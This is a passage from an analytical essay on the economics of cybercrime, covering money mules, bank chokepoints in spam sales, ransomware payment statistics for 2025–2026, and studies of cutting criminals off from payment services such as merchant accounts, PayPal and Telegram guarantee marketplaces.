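Florêncio and Herley limit their claims to the bank accounts of American consumers. Krebs thought this left out the most important victims, and said so in a comment on *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud*, Threatpost's news report about the paper. As jabenninghoff summarises the comment in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear the losses themselves. Krebs on Security (2010) had described one such firm, which lost $164,000. A prospective buyer withdrew, and the owner expected to go bankrupt.

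The paper does mention businesses, partly to show how often banks recover the money. In the five thefts it lists, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of $5 million. Krebs complained that these examples overlook the transfers that banks failed to reverse, and jabenninghoff considers that complaint fair. Florêncio and Herley also offer a rough calculation of the problem's size. If thieves took $10,000 a year from 1% of the 1.25 million American businesses with between 10 and 1,000 employees, the total would be $125 million a year.

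Krebs's objection seriously weakens the claim that mules, rather than account holders, lose the money. It weakens the claim that mules are the bottleneck much less, because thieves also used mules to rob businesses. If each mule moves slightly under $10,000, a $164,000 theft requires about 17 mules. jabenninghoff reaches a similar view and suggests that making recruitment harder might do more good than protecting passwords.

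### Banks and web domains in the spam trade

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites. They kept the shops that sold pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or pirated software, and traced them to 45 affiliate programmes, which run the shops and pay independent spammers a commission on sales. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 were completed. The card records identified the bank that collected the money for the seller.

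Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases, and three of them served more than 95% of the advertised goods. The researchers estimated that percentage by assuming that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which was true of their purchases with two exceptions. The 95% is a share of spam rather than sales, so it would give too much weight to any programme that advertised heavily and sold little.

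A step with few suppliers is a chokepoint only if those suppliers are hard to replace. A single Russian registrar, a company that registers web addresses, accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains, and 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. Spammers could have replaced either fairly easily, so Levchenko and colleagues compared what it would take to replace suppliers at different steps.

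| | Web domain | Merchant bank |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in use | One registrar had almost 40% of domains | Three banks served over 95% of goods |
| Alternatives | About 900 accredited registrars | Thousands of banks, but few that knowingly accept high-risk sellers |
| Cost of replacement | Under $1 in bulk | Setup fees, and money held back against complaints |
| Delay | Little, since switching is easy | Days or weeks, and at least five days through a middleman |

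Levchenko and colleagues continued to place orders for four months. Many programmes kept the same bank, most of the others moved to a bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. This suggests that few banks were willing to take the business, although nobody was forcing the programmes to look further. Brand owners later provided a real test by getting merchant accounts closed. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the listed banks for certain goods. A few test purchases would keep the list current, and defenders could update it faster than sellers could find a new bank.

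Payment was clearly a chokepoint in the spam trade, but it probably wasn't the binding constraint. A mule could forward only a limited amount of money, whereas a willing bank could presumably process as many card payments as a shop sent it. The prices also suggest that customers were harder to get than payment services. Programmes paid spammers 30–50% of each sale for bringing in a buyer. Banks charged high-risk sellers 10–20%, according to Thomas and colleagues, and held back another 20% for one to three months. Reaching buyers also took a large volume of email, since only about one message in 17,000 to 33,000 produced a click.

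So cheaper or more persuasive advertising might well have raised sales. Evading spam filters would have helped less than expected, because 20–40% of the revenue from emailed drug advertisements came from people who already wanted the pills, opened their junk folder and clicked on a link there.

### What the price of a bought-in step reveals

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues listed prices for most of the supporting steps of online crime. A thousand infected computers cost $100–180 in the United States or Britain and less than $10 outside Europe and the United States. Workers in poor countries solved a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups, for $1–2. Freelancers wrote English blog articles for $2–4 each. Language models can now write such articles almost for free, but this saves an offender at most $2–4 per article. The larger effect would come from any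 uses that were unprofitable at $2 per article but become profitable at a cent.

Prices can show which input is scarce. A thousand fake Google accounts cost about $30 until Google began requiring a phone number, and about $500 afterward, so the phone number made up most of the cost. An AI that solved the CAPTCHAs for free would then have reduced the price by less than 1%.

Defenders who targeted other parts of this trade achieved less. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them but didn't change its registration process, and the merchants restocked within two weeks. When Google restricted the cheap phone numbers that account sellers relied on, the price of Google accounts rose by 30–40%. The market still continued, so the restriction raised costs without imposing a hard limit.

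Thomas and colleagues single out payment, both between victims and criminals and among criminals, as a "unique bottleneck". They are cautious about the prices because some merchants asked $20 for CAPTCHA solutions that others sold for $1–2, and nobody knew how widely criminals used the services on offer. Asking prices may also hide a shortage if the cheap sellers are frauds.

### Dull work as a limit

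Some scarce inputs, such as the work of keeping a criminal service running, have no market price. Booter services knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed eleven people who ran or maintained these services, and compared the interviews with discussions on criminal forums and chat channels. The customers need no skill, but somebody has to keep the servers running, answer complaints and replace whatever hosting companies and payment firms shut down. The interviewees spent most of their time on chores like these.

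The work brings little respect from other hackers, and many people tire of it. One provider lost all motivation after almost a year of sitting at a screen, scanning and filtering over and over. Few people will do this for long, so the business is concentrated in a few providers, whose capacity others resell. One interviewee got 70% of his attack capacity from other sites. Collier and colleagues conclude that boredom limits involvement, and that repeated shutdowns may work better than their reputation suggests because they add to the tedium.

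Unlike a shortage of mules or banks, this limit consists entirely of work at a computer, which the operators had mostly failed to automate because they lacked technical skill. An AI system that wrote their scripts or answered their customers could plausibly remove much of that work, which would somewhat weaken controls that rely on wearing operators out. However, the finding comes from a small group of English-speaking providers, and Collier and colleagues caution that established organised crime groups may be different.

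### Payments since 2015

Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on the account holder not having sent the money. Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but if a fraudster persuades the account holder to make the payment, the customer has authorised it and the bank generally owes no refund under that rule. The fraudster also doesn't need a stolen password. Thomas and colleagues describe an old form of this fraud, the advance-fee scam, in which criminals build trust and then ask for an irreversible payment towards a prize or an inheritance. The mule in the $9,000 example was the victim of a similar scam, talked into wiring away money that the bank would later reclaim.

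Mules still take part, but their accounts now serve mainly to hide where the money went. The magazine of the Community Bankers Association of Kansas describes victims at other banks who follow the fraudster's instructions and send money to a mule's account. The mule forwards it within days or even hours, often to a cryptocurrency exchange. If a complaint no longer leads to an automatic refund and reversal, one mule may be able to forward many more transfers than in Krebs's time.

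Instant payments have the same effect. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023, moves money between American banks within seconds, and the transfers are final. Banks once had days to notice and reverse a theft, but now the money may have left the mule's account before the victim suspects anything.

Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a money mule, since a victim can buy it and send it straight to the offender. It was still a minor method in 2015. Thomas and colleagues found that most sellers of hacking services preferred WebMoney and PayPal, and noted that cryptocurrency only shifts the risk to the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money.

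All these changes let the same number of mules move more money, so the old ratios don't indicate how tight cash-out is today. They also make persuasion a larger part of the work, because someone has to win each victim's trust. Around 2010, cheaper password theft would have added little to total fraud. Cheaper conversation could add a good deal to scams in which the victim pays, if persuading people takes up most of the scammers' time and their mule accounts can take more money. How much more they can take depends partly on whether the banks that hold them recognise suspicious money as it arrives. According to the Kansas magazine, much fraud-detection technology was designed around money going out.

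## Ransomware statistics: more attacks, flat payments

Ransomware gangs name many of their victims on public websites, which researchers use to estimate the number of attacks. They estimate the money the attacks bring in from ransom payments recorded on public ledgers. In 2025, the number of victims the gangs claimed rose by half, while payments hardly changed.

The gangs' revenue is the product of three numbers:

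revenue = victims × payment rate × average payment

If the number of victims rises by 50% and revenue stays flat, the share of victims who pay multiplied by the average payment must have fallen by a third. This is true whatever the cause, but only if all three numbers describe the same victims, which they rarely do in published statistics.

### Revenue per claimed victim

The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that victims paid $820 million in ransoms in 2025, 8% less than the revised 2024 total of $892 million. Claimed victims rose 50%, so revenue per claimed victim fell by about 39%.

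Part of that drop will probably disappear as Chainalysis links more payments to gangs. It first estimated 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure by a tenth, and it expects similar revisions to bring the 2025 total close to or above $900 million. At $900 million, total payments would be 1% higher than in 2024 instead of slightly lower. Revenue per claimed victim would still be about 33% lower, so the revisions would explain little of that fall.

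Chainalysis puts the payment rate for 2025 at 28%, potentially the lowest on record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports a fall from 63% the previous year to 29%. Coveware, a firm owned by the backup company Veeam that helps victims respond and negotiate, has seen a much smaller decline. Its quarterly rates, in Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), average 30% for 2024 and 24% for 2025. The two sets of rates imply opposite changes in the average payment.

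| Change from 2024 to 2025 | With Chainalysis's rates | With Coveware's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed victims | +50% | +50% |
| Payment rate | 63% to 29% | 30% to 24% |
| Paying victims | −31% | +19% |
| Implied average payment | +33% | −23% |

Either fewer victims paid larger amounts, or more victims paid smaller ones. The two companies' figures nearly match for 2025 but differ by a factor of two for 2024, so the sudden drop in Chainalysis's rate may partly reflect which cases it could see.

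Chainalysis also reports that the median payment rose 368%, from $12,738 to $59,556. The identity uses the average payment, not the median. Substituting the median, with Chainalysis's payment rates, would imply that revenue more than tripled. A median can rise this much when many very small payments disappear, which hardly affects the total.

A lower payment rate also inflates the count of victims, because gangs often remove victims who pay from their leak sites or never list them. If gangs attack 100 organisations a month and list everyone who refuses to pay, a fall in the payment rate from 30% to 24% lengthens the list from 70 names to 76, or about 9%. At Coveware's rates, a 50% rise in listed victims would therefore correspond to a rise of about 38% in attacks. At Chainalysis's rates, the list would have nearly doubled without any extra attacks, so a 50% rise would mean that attacks fell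 in 2025. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to distrust the 63%.

### The price of initial access

The price of access to victims' networks appears to have fallen, as we would expect if AI and other automation have made break-ins easier. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price fell 69%, from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. SANS, a security training organisation, gives about $671 for 2025. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automated collection of access, AI-assisted tools and a large supply of passwords from infostealers, malware that copies login details from infected computers. Verified access that gives control over a large company's network still sells at a premium.

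Average asking prices rose forty-fold in figures from the security company Rapid7, but this mostly reflects a change in the mix of access for sale, and perhaps a few extravagant asking prices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that Rapid7 found an average of just over $2,700 on three forums in the second half of 2024. A year later the average was $113,275, but Rapid7 had added two forums, which supplied 81% of the new sample's sale threads, and the companies whose access was for sale had an average claimed revenue of $3.2 billion. Darkweb IQ's average could be skewed in the other direction if the share of poor-quality access has grown.

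Darkweb IQ also reports the number of accesses that brokers offered privately, which rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June, then fell to 675 the following January. So by early 2026 the price was well below its 2025 average, although brokers were offering only 4% more accesses than a year earlier. Extra supply alone should have increased the quantity as well as lowering the price, so either buyers wanted less or the access had become worse. Darkweb IQ does describe a glut of access that is cheap but hard to use. A shortage at a later step would produce roughly this pattern, though the data cover offers rather than completed sales.

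Brokers' total income is less consistent with the predictions from theory. Chainalysis estimates that they received at least $14 million in 2025, about the same as in 2024. That is 1.7% of ransom payments, against 1.6% the year before, so criminals did not spend a smaller share on the step that had become cheaper. (The comparison is rough, because brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who don't use ransomware.)

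The small share also limits how much cheaper access could have raised output. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making an input free when it accounts for 2% of costs raises output by only 1 or 2% at the elasticities they consider most plausible. But the access step's true share must be higher, because some affiliates break in themselves and their labour isn't counted in brokers' income. Much of the saving from AI would presumably come from reducing that labour.

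Chainalysis found that after the days in 2025 when brokers' income was in the top quarter, ransom payments and the number of American victims on leak sites both rose above their usual level over the next 30 days. This counts against the idea that gangs simply have more access than they can use, since buying more should not then have led to more ransoms. But gangs may also buy access when they have people free to use it, in which case spare capacity in the later steps leads to the purchases.

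### Bank reports

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. According to its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), incidents fell by 2% from 2023 to 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476, while payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion to about $734 million.

This resembles the later pattern in Chainalysis's figures, but "incident" means something different here. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports concern victims who did not pay, so FinCEN's incident count is closer to a count of paying victims, which is the product of the identity's first two terms. That count was flat, while the average payment per incident fell from roughly $730,000 to $500,000. The median transaction fell only 11%, to $155,257, so most of the decline probably came from the largest payments.

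FinCEN links the decline to police action against two gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The payment data fit this explanation. ALPHV/BlackCat had taken about $395 million over the three years, more than any other gang, with a median of about $259,000 per incident. Removing a gang that specialised in large ransoms would reduce total payments much more than the number of incidents.

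The dollar amounts are less reliable than the trend. Banks report attempted as well as completed payments, and several reports can cover the same money. FinCEN's annual figures add up to almost $2.5 billion for the three years, but its summary gives "more than $2.1 billion". FinCEN's median for 2024 is also twelve times Chainalysis's. Chainalysis evidently counts many small payments that no bank reports, which makes it more plausible that the loss of such payments explains the 368% jump.

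### Figures for 2026

The number of victims claimed by ransomware gangs reached a new record in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), and Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint Security counted 2,760. The agreement between these counts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because companies that count leak-site posts largely rely on the same gangs' claims.

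GuidePoint also negotiates with gangs, so its data can fill in every term of the identity. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives these figures for GuidePoint's own clients and for the leak sites.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims on leak sites | about 1,580 | 2,760 | 1.75 |
| Share of clients who paid | 50% | just under 21% | 0.41 |
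| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 | 1.34 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.97, so if GuidePoint's clients were typical, gangs would have earned about 3% less than a year earlier despite claiming 75% more victims. But the rates come from only 18 negotiations in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and only about six clients paid in the later quarter. Two more payments of average size would have turned the fall into a rise of almost 30%.

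The number of active gangs rose from 76 to 112, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in victims. The rest came from more victims per gang. With total revenue flat, the average gang would have earned about a third less. Theory predicts such a fall when new gangs can enter easily, although the same criminals may simply be using more names.

Coveware's cases look less favourable to victims. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports an average payment of $680,081 for the first quarter. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average almost tripled in the next quarter, mainly because one gang, Silent Ransom Group, stole files from prominent law firms and obtained a few very large payments. The gang often stole the files by phoning staff and posing as IT support, and sometimes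 by sending someone to the office. The third-quarter figures come from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

| 2026 | Payment rate | Median payment | Average payment | Average per case, paid or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 23% | $300,750 | $680,081 | $156,000 |
| Q2 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 | $357,000 |
| Q3 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 | about $210,000 |

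The last column is the payment rate times the average payment. It rose while the payment rate was at or near its record low, so a low payment rate does not guarantee low income for criminals. Veeam cautions that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. Still, total payments, which were flat in 2025, could well grow in 2026 if a few gangs keep finding victims with such sensitive files.

### Why fewer victims pay

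Coveware's payment rate began falling long before AI could have had much influence. Veeam gives seven annual averages, apparently for 2019 to 2025: 77%, 70%, 49%, 41%, 37%, 30% and 24%. More than two-thirds of the decline had happened by 2022.

Better backups are one likely cause, and Coveware and Arete, another response firm, both credit them with some of the improvement. Backups don't help when attackers threaten to publish stolen data, but victims seem to have learned that paying achieves very little in those cases. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In 2026, a leak of Silent Ransom Group's internal chats exposed the names of victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

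Gangs have also shifted toward stealing data without encrypting anything, which takes less work, but only 15% of such victims in Coveware's cases paid in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the decline in the overall payment rate may therefore reflect criminals choosing easier attacks that succeed less often. The extreme case is the mass campaign, in which a gang uses one flaw in a supplier's software to steal data from all of the supplier's customers. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) argues that hundreds of victims no longer guarantee hundreds of chances to get paid. The gang Clop named about 71 victims of a flaw in one company's engineering software in 2026, and GuidePoint has confirmed no payments. Most of the stolen files were technical designs, whose exposure creates less legal pressure than a leak of customers' personal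 data.

Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year, supports this interpretation. Among victims whose data was encrypted, 48% paid, about the same as the four-year average. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, so if no other victims paid, about 27% of all victims did, almost the same as Chainalysis's figure for 2025. Victims who have lost the use of their files may be no more likely to refuse payment than before. This matters because Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption, and Sophos found that the share of attacks ending in encryption had already risen from 50% to 56%.

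A shift to smaller victims is a weaker explanation for the flat payments. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, which supplied Chainalysis's victim counts, sees gangs moving towards small and medium-sized firms because they assume such firms pay faster. That shift would help explain a falling average payment, but it would explain a falling payment rate only if the gangs' assumption is wrong. In Coveware's cases, however, the median victim's size rose to 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026.

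False claims certainly exaggerate the growth. In 2025, Arete saw gangs repost old victims and copy names from each other's sites. But about a third of that year's claims would have to be false to explain the whole drop in revenue per victim, or more if some of the 2024 claims were false too. Nobody has shown that so many were false.

Police action may also have lowered the payment rate indirectly. After the large gangs broke up, smaller ones without an established brand took their place, and victims may trust them less. If AI makes it easier to start a gang, it could add to this distrust and reduce every gang's income. Coveware's figures give only mixed support, since one-person and very small operations rose to 17% of cases in the second quarter of 2026 but fell to 6% in the third.

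The explanations overlap, and none of the sources measures how much each contributes. Victims' refusal to pay, because they have backups or because criminals have broken past promises, seems to have the best support, since the decline is so long and steady. If so, the tightest limit on ransomware is now the victim's decision to pay rather than anything the criminals find difficult.

### What the figures can't show about AI

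Rising attacks and flat revenue are consistent with AI having eased the early steps and left the victim's decision whether to pay as the binding constraint, but the same figures could have arisen without AI. Infostealers could have made access cheaper, the break-up of large gangs could have increased the number of attackers, and victims could have kept learning how to avoid paying. Chainalysis, FinCEN and the firms that count leak-site posts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Investigators often don't know how the attackers got in, let alone which tools they used. Because AI can help defenders as well as attackers, flat revenue may also reflect large effects that offset each other.

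GuidePoint nevertheless advises insurers to stop assuming that attackers' effort limits the number of attacks, citing intrusions in which AI agents did part of the work. Those cases are better evidence about AI than the totals are. A statistical test would need something like attack counts by method of entry, to compare methods that AI helps a lot with methods it barely affects.

### Flat revenue and rising harm

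Ransoms are a small part of what ransomware costs. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage. That is three times what all ransomware gangs earned that year, according to Chainalysis.

Most attacks are far smaller, but the average cost of recovery in the Sophos survey was $1.7 million, 11% more than a year earlier. At that average, recovery would cost the 2,760 victims GuidePoint counted in one quarter a total of $4.7 billion. Victims on leak sites probably differ from the organisations in the survey, and some of the gangs' claims are false. But even at a tenth of the cost per victim, the total would be more than twice the $205 million that gangs collected in an average quarter of 2025.

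Refusing to pay can also raise the victim's losses. Veeam describes two casino companies that gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. Refusals also deter gangs less as attacks get cheaper. With an average payment of $321,000, an attack that costs $10,000 breaks even when about 3% of victims pay. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, about 0.3% is enough. If the payment rate falls from 40% to 20%, the gangs' income halves, but cheap attacks remain very profitable.

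Ransom totals may also leave out part of the criminals' income. Google Cloud expects lower profits to push some of them to make money from hacked networks in other ways. A gang that sold stolen data instead of collecting a ransom would lower the total without helping the victim.

### Payment bans and reporting duties

Several governments have passed or proposed laws to restrict or monitor ransom payments. North Carolina and Florida prohibit state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other victims to notify it before they pay. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

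A ban on payments by public bodies would cover organisations that often pay. In the Sophos survey, 72% of local and state government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector. If everyone obeyed the ban and gangs knew it, attacks on those bodies would bring in no ransoms. But gangs that collect network access in bulk may not check whether a ban covers a victim before they attack, and they may doubt that a hospital with no working systems will obey the law. They can also turn to organisations outside the ban. Meanwhile, public bodies could not buy a decryption key, so their losses could rise for some time before any deterrent effect appears.

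It is hard to tell whether the existing bans have reduced attacks. An effective ban could even increase the number of public bodies named on leak sites, since fewer of them would pay to stay off. A fair test would compare attacks on covered and uncovered organisations before and after the ban, including attacks that never became public.

Reporting duties could supply that information, but only if they extend to victims who refuse to pay. FinCEN's data come from reports that banks are required to file. They describe payments in detail but include almost nothing about refusals, so they can't be used to calculate a payment rate. Australia requires victims to report only payments, which leaves the same gap unless another source supplies the number of attacks.

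International coordination has recently been weak. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which has 76 member countries and organisations, held its sixth summit in Singapore in October 2026. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, note that the summit, unlike earlier ones, ended without a published joint statement. Gangs can respond to a national ban on ransom payments by seeking payment in other countries, so the effect of bans on gangs' total revenue depends on how many countries adopt them.

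## Natural experiments: cutting criminals off from payment services

The sudden loss of a service tests whether it is a chokepoint more directly than its price or the number of providers does. When a card network forces a bank to close a counterfeiter's account, the counterfeiter has to find another bank, and researchers can measure how long that takes by continuing to place orders. A processor's fee reflects the cost of the present arrangement, which may be cheap only because nobody has attacked it. In 2010, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam, but nothing forced the sellers to look for a fourth, so that figure doesn't show how hard it would have been to find one.

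The test needs a comparison group, because criminals lose payment services for many reasons. If a fifth of sellers stop taking payments after a complaint, that is only weak evidence that complaints work if almost as many stop after losing an account without a complaint.

### Complaints against merchant accounts

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes more than two years of orders placed with 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 went through, and cooperating card issuers told the researchers which bank and merchant account had taken the money. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised its fines for banks that served counterfeiters. Brand owners then made their own test purchases and reported the accounts to the card networks. The researchers obtained the dates and targets of about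 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

Some accounts also disappeared without a complaint, for instance because too many customers had demanded refunds. The researchers therefore compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not, looking at what happened after the programmes stopped using them.

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint | Complaint |
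|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Failed, with no later success | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints made little difference to whether a programme could still take payments, and the gap of three percentage points could easily be chance. But they made the programme much more likely to have to change banks, which is expensive. Banks that accept high-risk sellers commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. With steady sales, that amounts to 9 to 18 days' revenue, and a seller who loses the account may lose all of it. McCoy and colleagues say the sum can often exceed $1 million, whereas the test purchase that starts a complaint costs a few tens of dollars.

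The comparison is imperfect because brand owners chose their targets. Some accounts in the other group probably also closed under pressure, for example because a bank had become nervous about the whole trade, which would make complaints look less effective than they were. An order can also fail because the seller recognised a researcher, rather than because it had no bank.

### Persistence, and the cost of screening customers

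Complaints did more damage to software sellers than to pharmacies. After a complaint, no further purchases succeeded through 6 of 16 software accounts (38%), compared with 8 of 44 (18%) without a complaint. For pharmacies, the failure rate was lower after complaints, at 4 of 32 (13%) compared with 26 of 141 (18%). The software result rests on very few accounts, and two fewer failures would have reduced the rate to 25%, but other evidence supports it. Four banks had handled the purchases from 13 software programmes. From late November 2011, the payments were spread across eleven new banks, and three of the original four no longer appeared. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, but McCoy and colleagues also describe card sales of counterfeit software as decimated.

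Part of the disruption came instead from a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time, which involved Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the three banks that disappeared.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence. A large software company went after every programme and complained about each new account, whereas action against pharmacies was patchy. Suppose a bank would earn $10,000 a month from a counterfeiter and faces a $50,000 fine if someone complains. It profits if the account lasts a year, but loses money if a complaint is certain within a month. Patchy enforcement therefore leaves the risk worth taking for a new bank. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, lost two accounts, opened two more at the same banks, lost those as well, and moved to two banks in China. Pharmacies were also more profitable and more sophisticated than software sellers, so persistence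 may not explain the whole difference.

Two software programmes survived because they stopped selling the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner can complain about counterfeits of it, and no other company complained.

Pharmacies defended themselves by screening out test buyers, who need a completed purchase to trace an account. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers before processing an order. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription. Real customers disliked these checks. After one programme began requiring photo identification, one of its advertisers reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some programmes accepted orders only from existing customers, although repeat orders make up only about 30% of a typical pharmacy's sales. So the complaints reduced sales even at programmes that kept their banks, a loss the table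 doesn't show.

Many pharmacies also disguised what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code, but by the study's last two months around 70% were labelled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. By 2016 specialists had taken over the evasion, so sellers still needed a bank but could buy help in keeping one. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes processors that filtered out test purchases for many counterfeiters at once and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

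### PayPal and attack-for-hire services

Attack-for-hire services, or booters, mostly took payment through PayPal. In *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), Karami, Park and McCoy tracked the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014. They then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze the money in them. The average account's lifespan fell from about eight days to about three, and the share of time that PayPal payment was unavailable rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 services closed.

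A rough calculation shows how much of this came from slower replacement. If an account lasts L days and replacing it takes R days, the booter lacks PayPal for a share of the time equal to

R / (L + R)

The figures from before the action imply that replacing an account took about two days. At that speed, shorter-lived accounts alone would have raised the share to 39%. The share reached 63%, so replacement must have slowed to about five days, although this estimate also counts booters that had given up on PayPal.

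The study has no comparison group, because PayPal also looked for other booters and acted against them. Karami and colleagues had selected booters whose PayPal payments worked at least half the time beforehand, so some decline was likely even without PayPal's action. But the share of booters able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two, which is too sudden to be ordinary turnover.

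*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analysed two years of leaked records from vDOS, a large booter, covering 915,000 attacks and over $597,000 in revenue. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes its main results. In August 2015, when PayPal's action began to take effect, vDOS's PayPal payments were $12,458 below their average for the previous five months. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, making up about half the loss. vDOS also tried other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September but only $1,700 the following June, probably because the processors found out what it sold. Monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000.

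Much of the growth in Bitcoin payments presumably came from new customers, not from PayPal customers who switched. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy) used the same records and found that customers who had paid by regulated means were unlikely to move to Bitcoin. An earlier comparison in KrebsOnSecurity (2015) is consistent with this. A booter that took only Bitcoin turned 2% of its sign-ups into paying customers, compared with 15% for another booter, though the two may have differed in other ways.

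One reader of the 2017 article objected that less than half of vDOS's PayPal income reached its owners, because PayPal kept freezing accounts. If so, $20,000 in Bitcoin might have been worth as much to them as $40,000 through PayPal. Nobody has verified this, but it is a reason not to treat revenue as profit. The effect on victims is clearer, since vDOS's attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Some of its customers may have gone to rivals, in which case total attacks fell by less.

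These results depend heavily on who is paying. Someone who wants to knock a rival off a video game for $10 can easily lose interest if paying means learning to use Bitcoin. A company that has decided to pay a ransom will learn, and so will a scam victim who believes an investment is about to make them rich. Taking away convenient payment methods should therefore work much better against crimes with casual customers than against extortion.

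### Huione Guarantee and its successors

Karami and colleagues expected payments between criminals to be harder to disrupt than payments from ordinary customers, and events on the messaging app Telegram support this. Huione Guarantee was a Telegram marketplace where scammers bought stolen data, fake investment websites and money laundering services. Merchants left a deposit that the marketplace could use to compensate buyers they cheated. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic puts the marketplace's total transactions at $31 billion or more.

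Telegram banned Huione's channels in May 2025. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports Elliptic's finding that by late June, payments into Huione had fallen almost to zero, while payments into another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, had risen to match Huione's former volume. Many of Tudou's merchants used Huione Pay, a payment company in the same group as Huione. TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% after the ban and then settled about 10% above its previous level. On these measures, displacement was complete within six weeks. Without a comparison group, though, it isn't clear how fast the trade would have grown if Telegram hadn't imposed the ban.

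Huione had prepared for the loss by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). The merchants lost their meeting place but kept their money, their customers and their payment company. Telegram also soon stopped acting against such marketplaces, Robinson told The Hacker News, and Xinbi Guarantee, another marketplace it had banned in May, opened new channels. A later Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* put Tudou and Xinbi together at close to $2 billion a month.

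Governments did more lasting damage to individual companies. ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down* reports that Cambodia's central bank revoked Huione Pay's licence and liquidated its assets. Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Later that year Xinbi was handling $35 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a month, little more than half of what the two markets had handled together. Either the closure reduced the trade, or merchants moved to the dozens of smaller markets that RUSI mentions.

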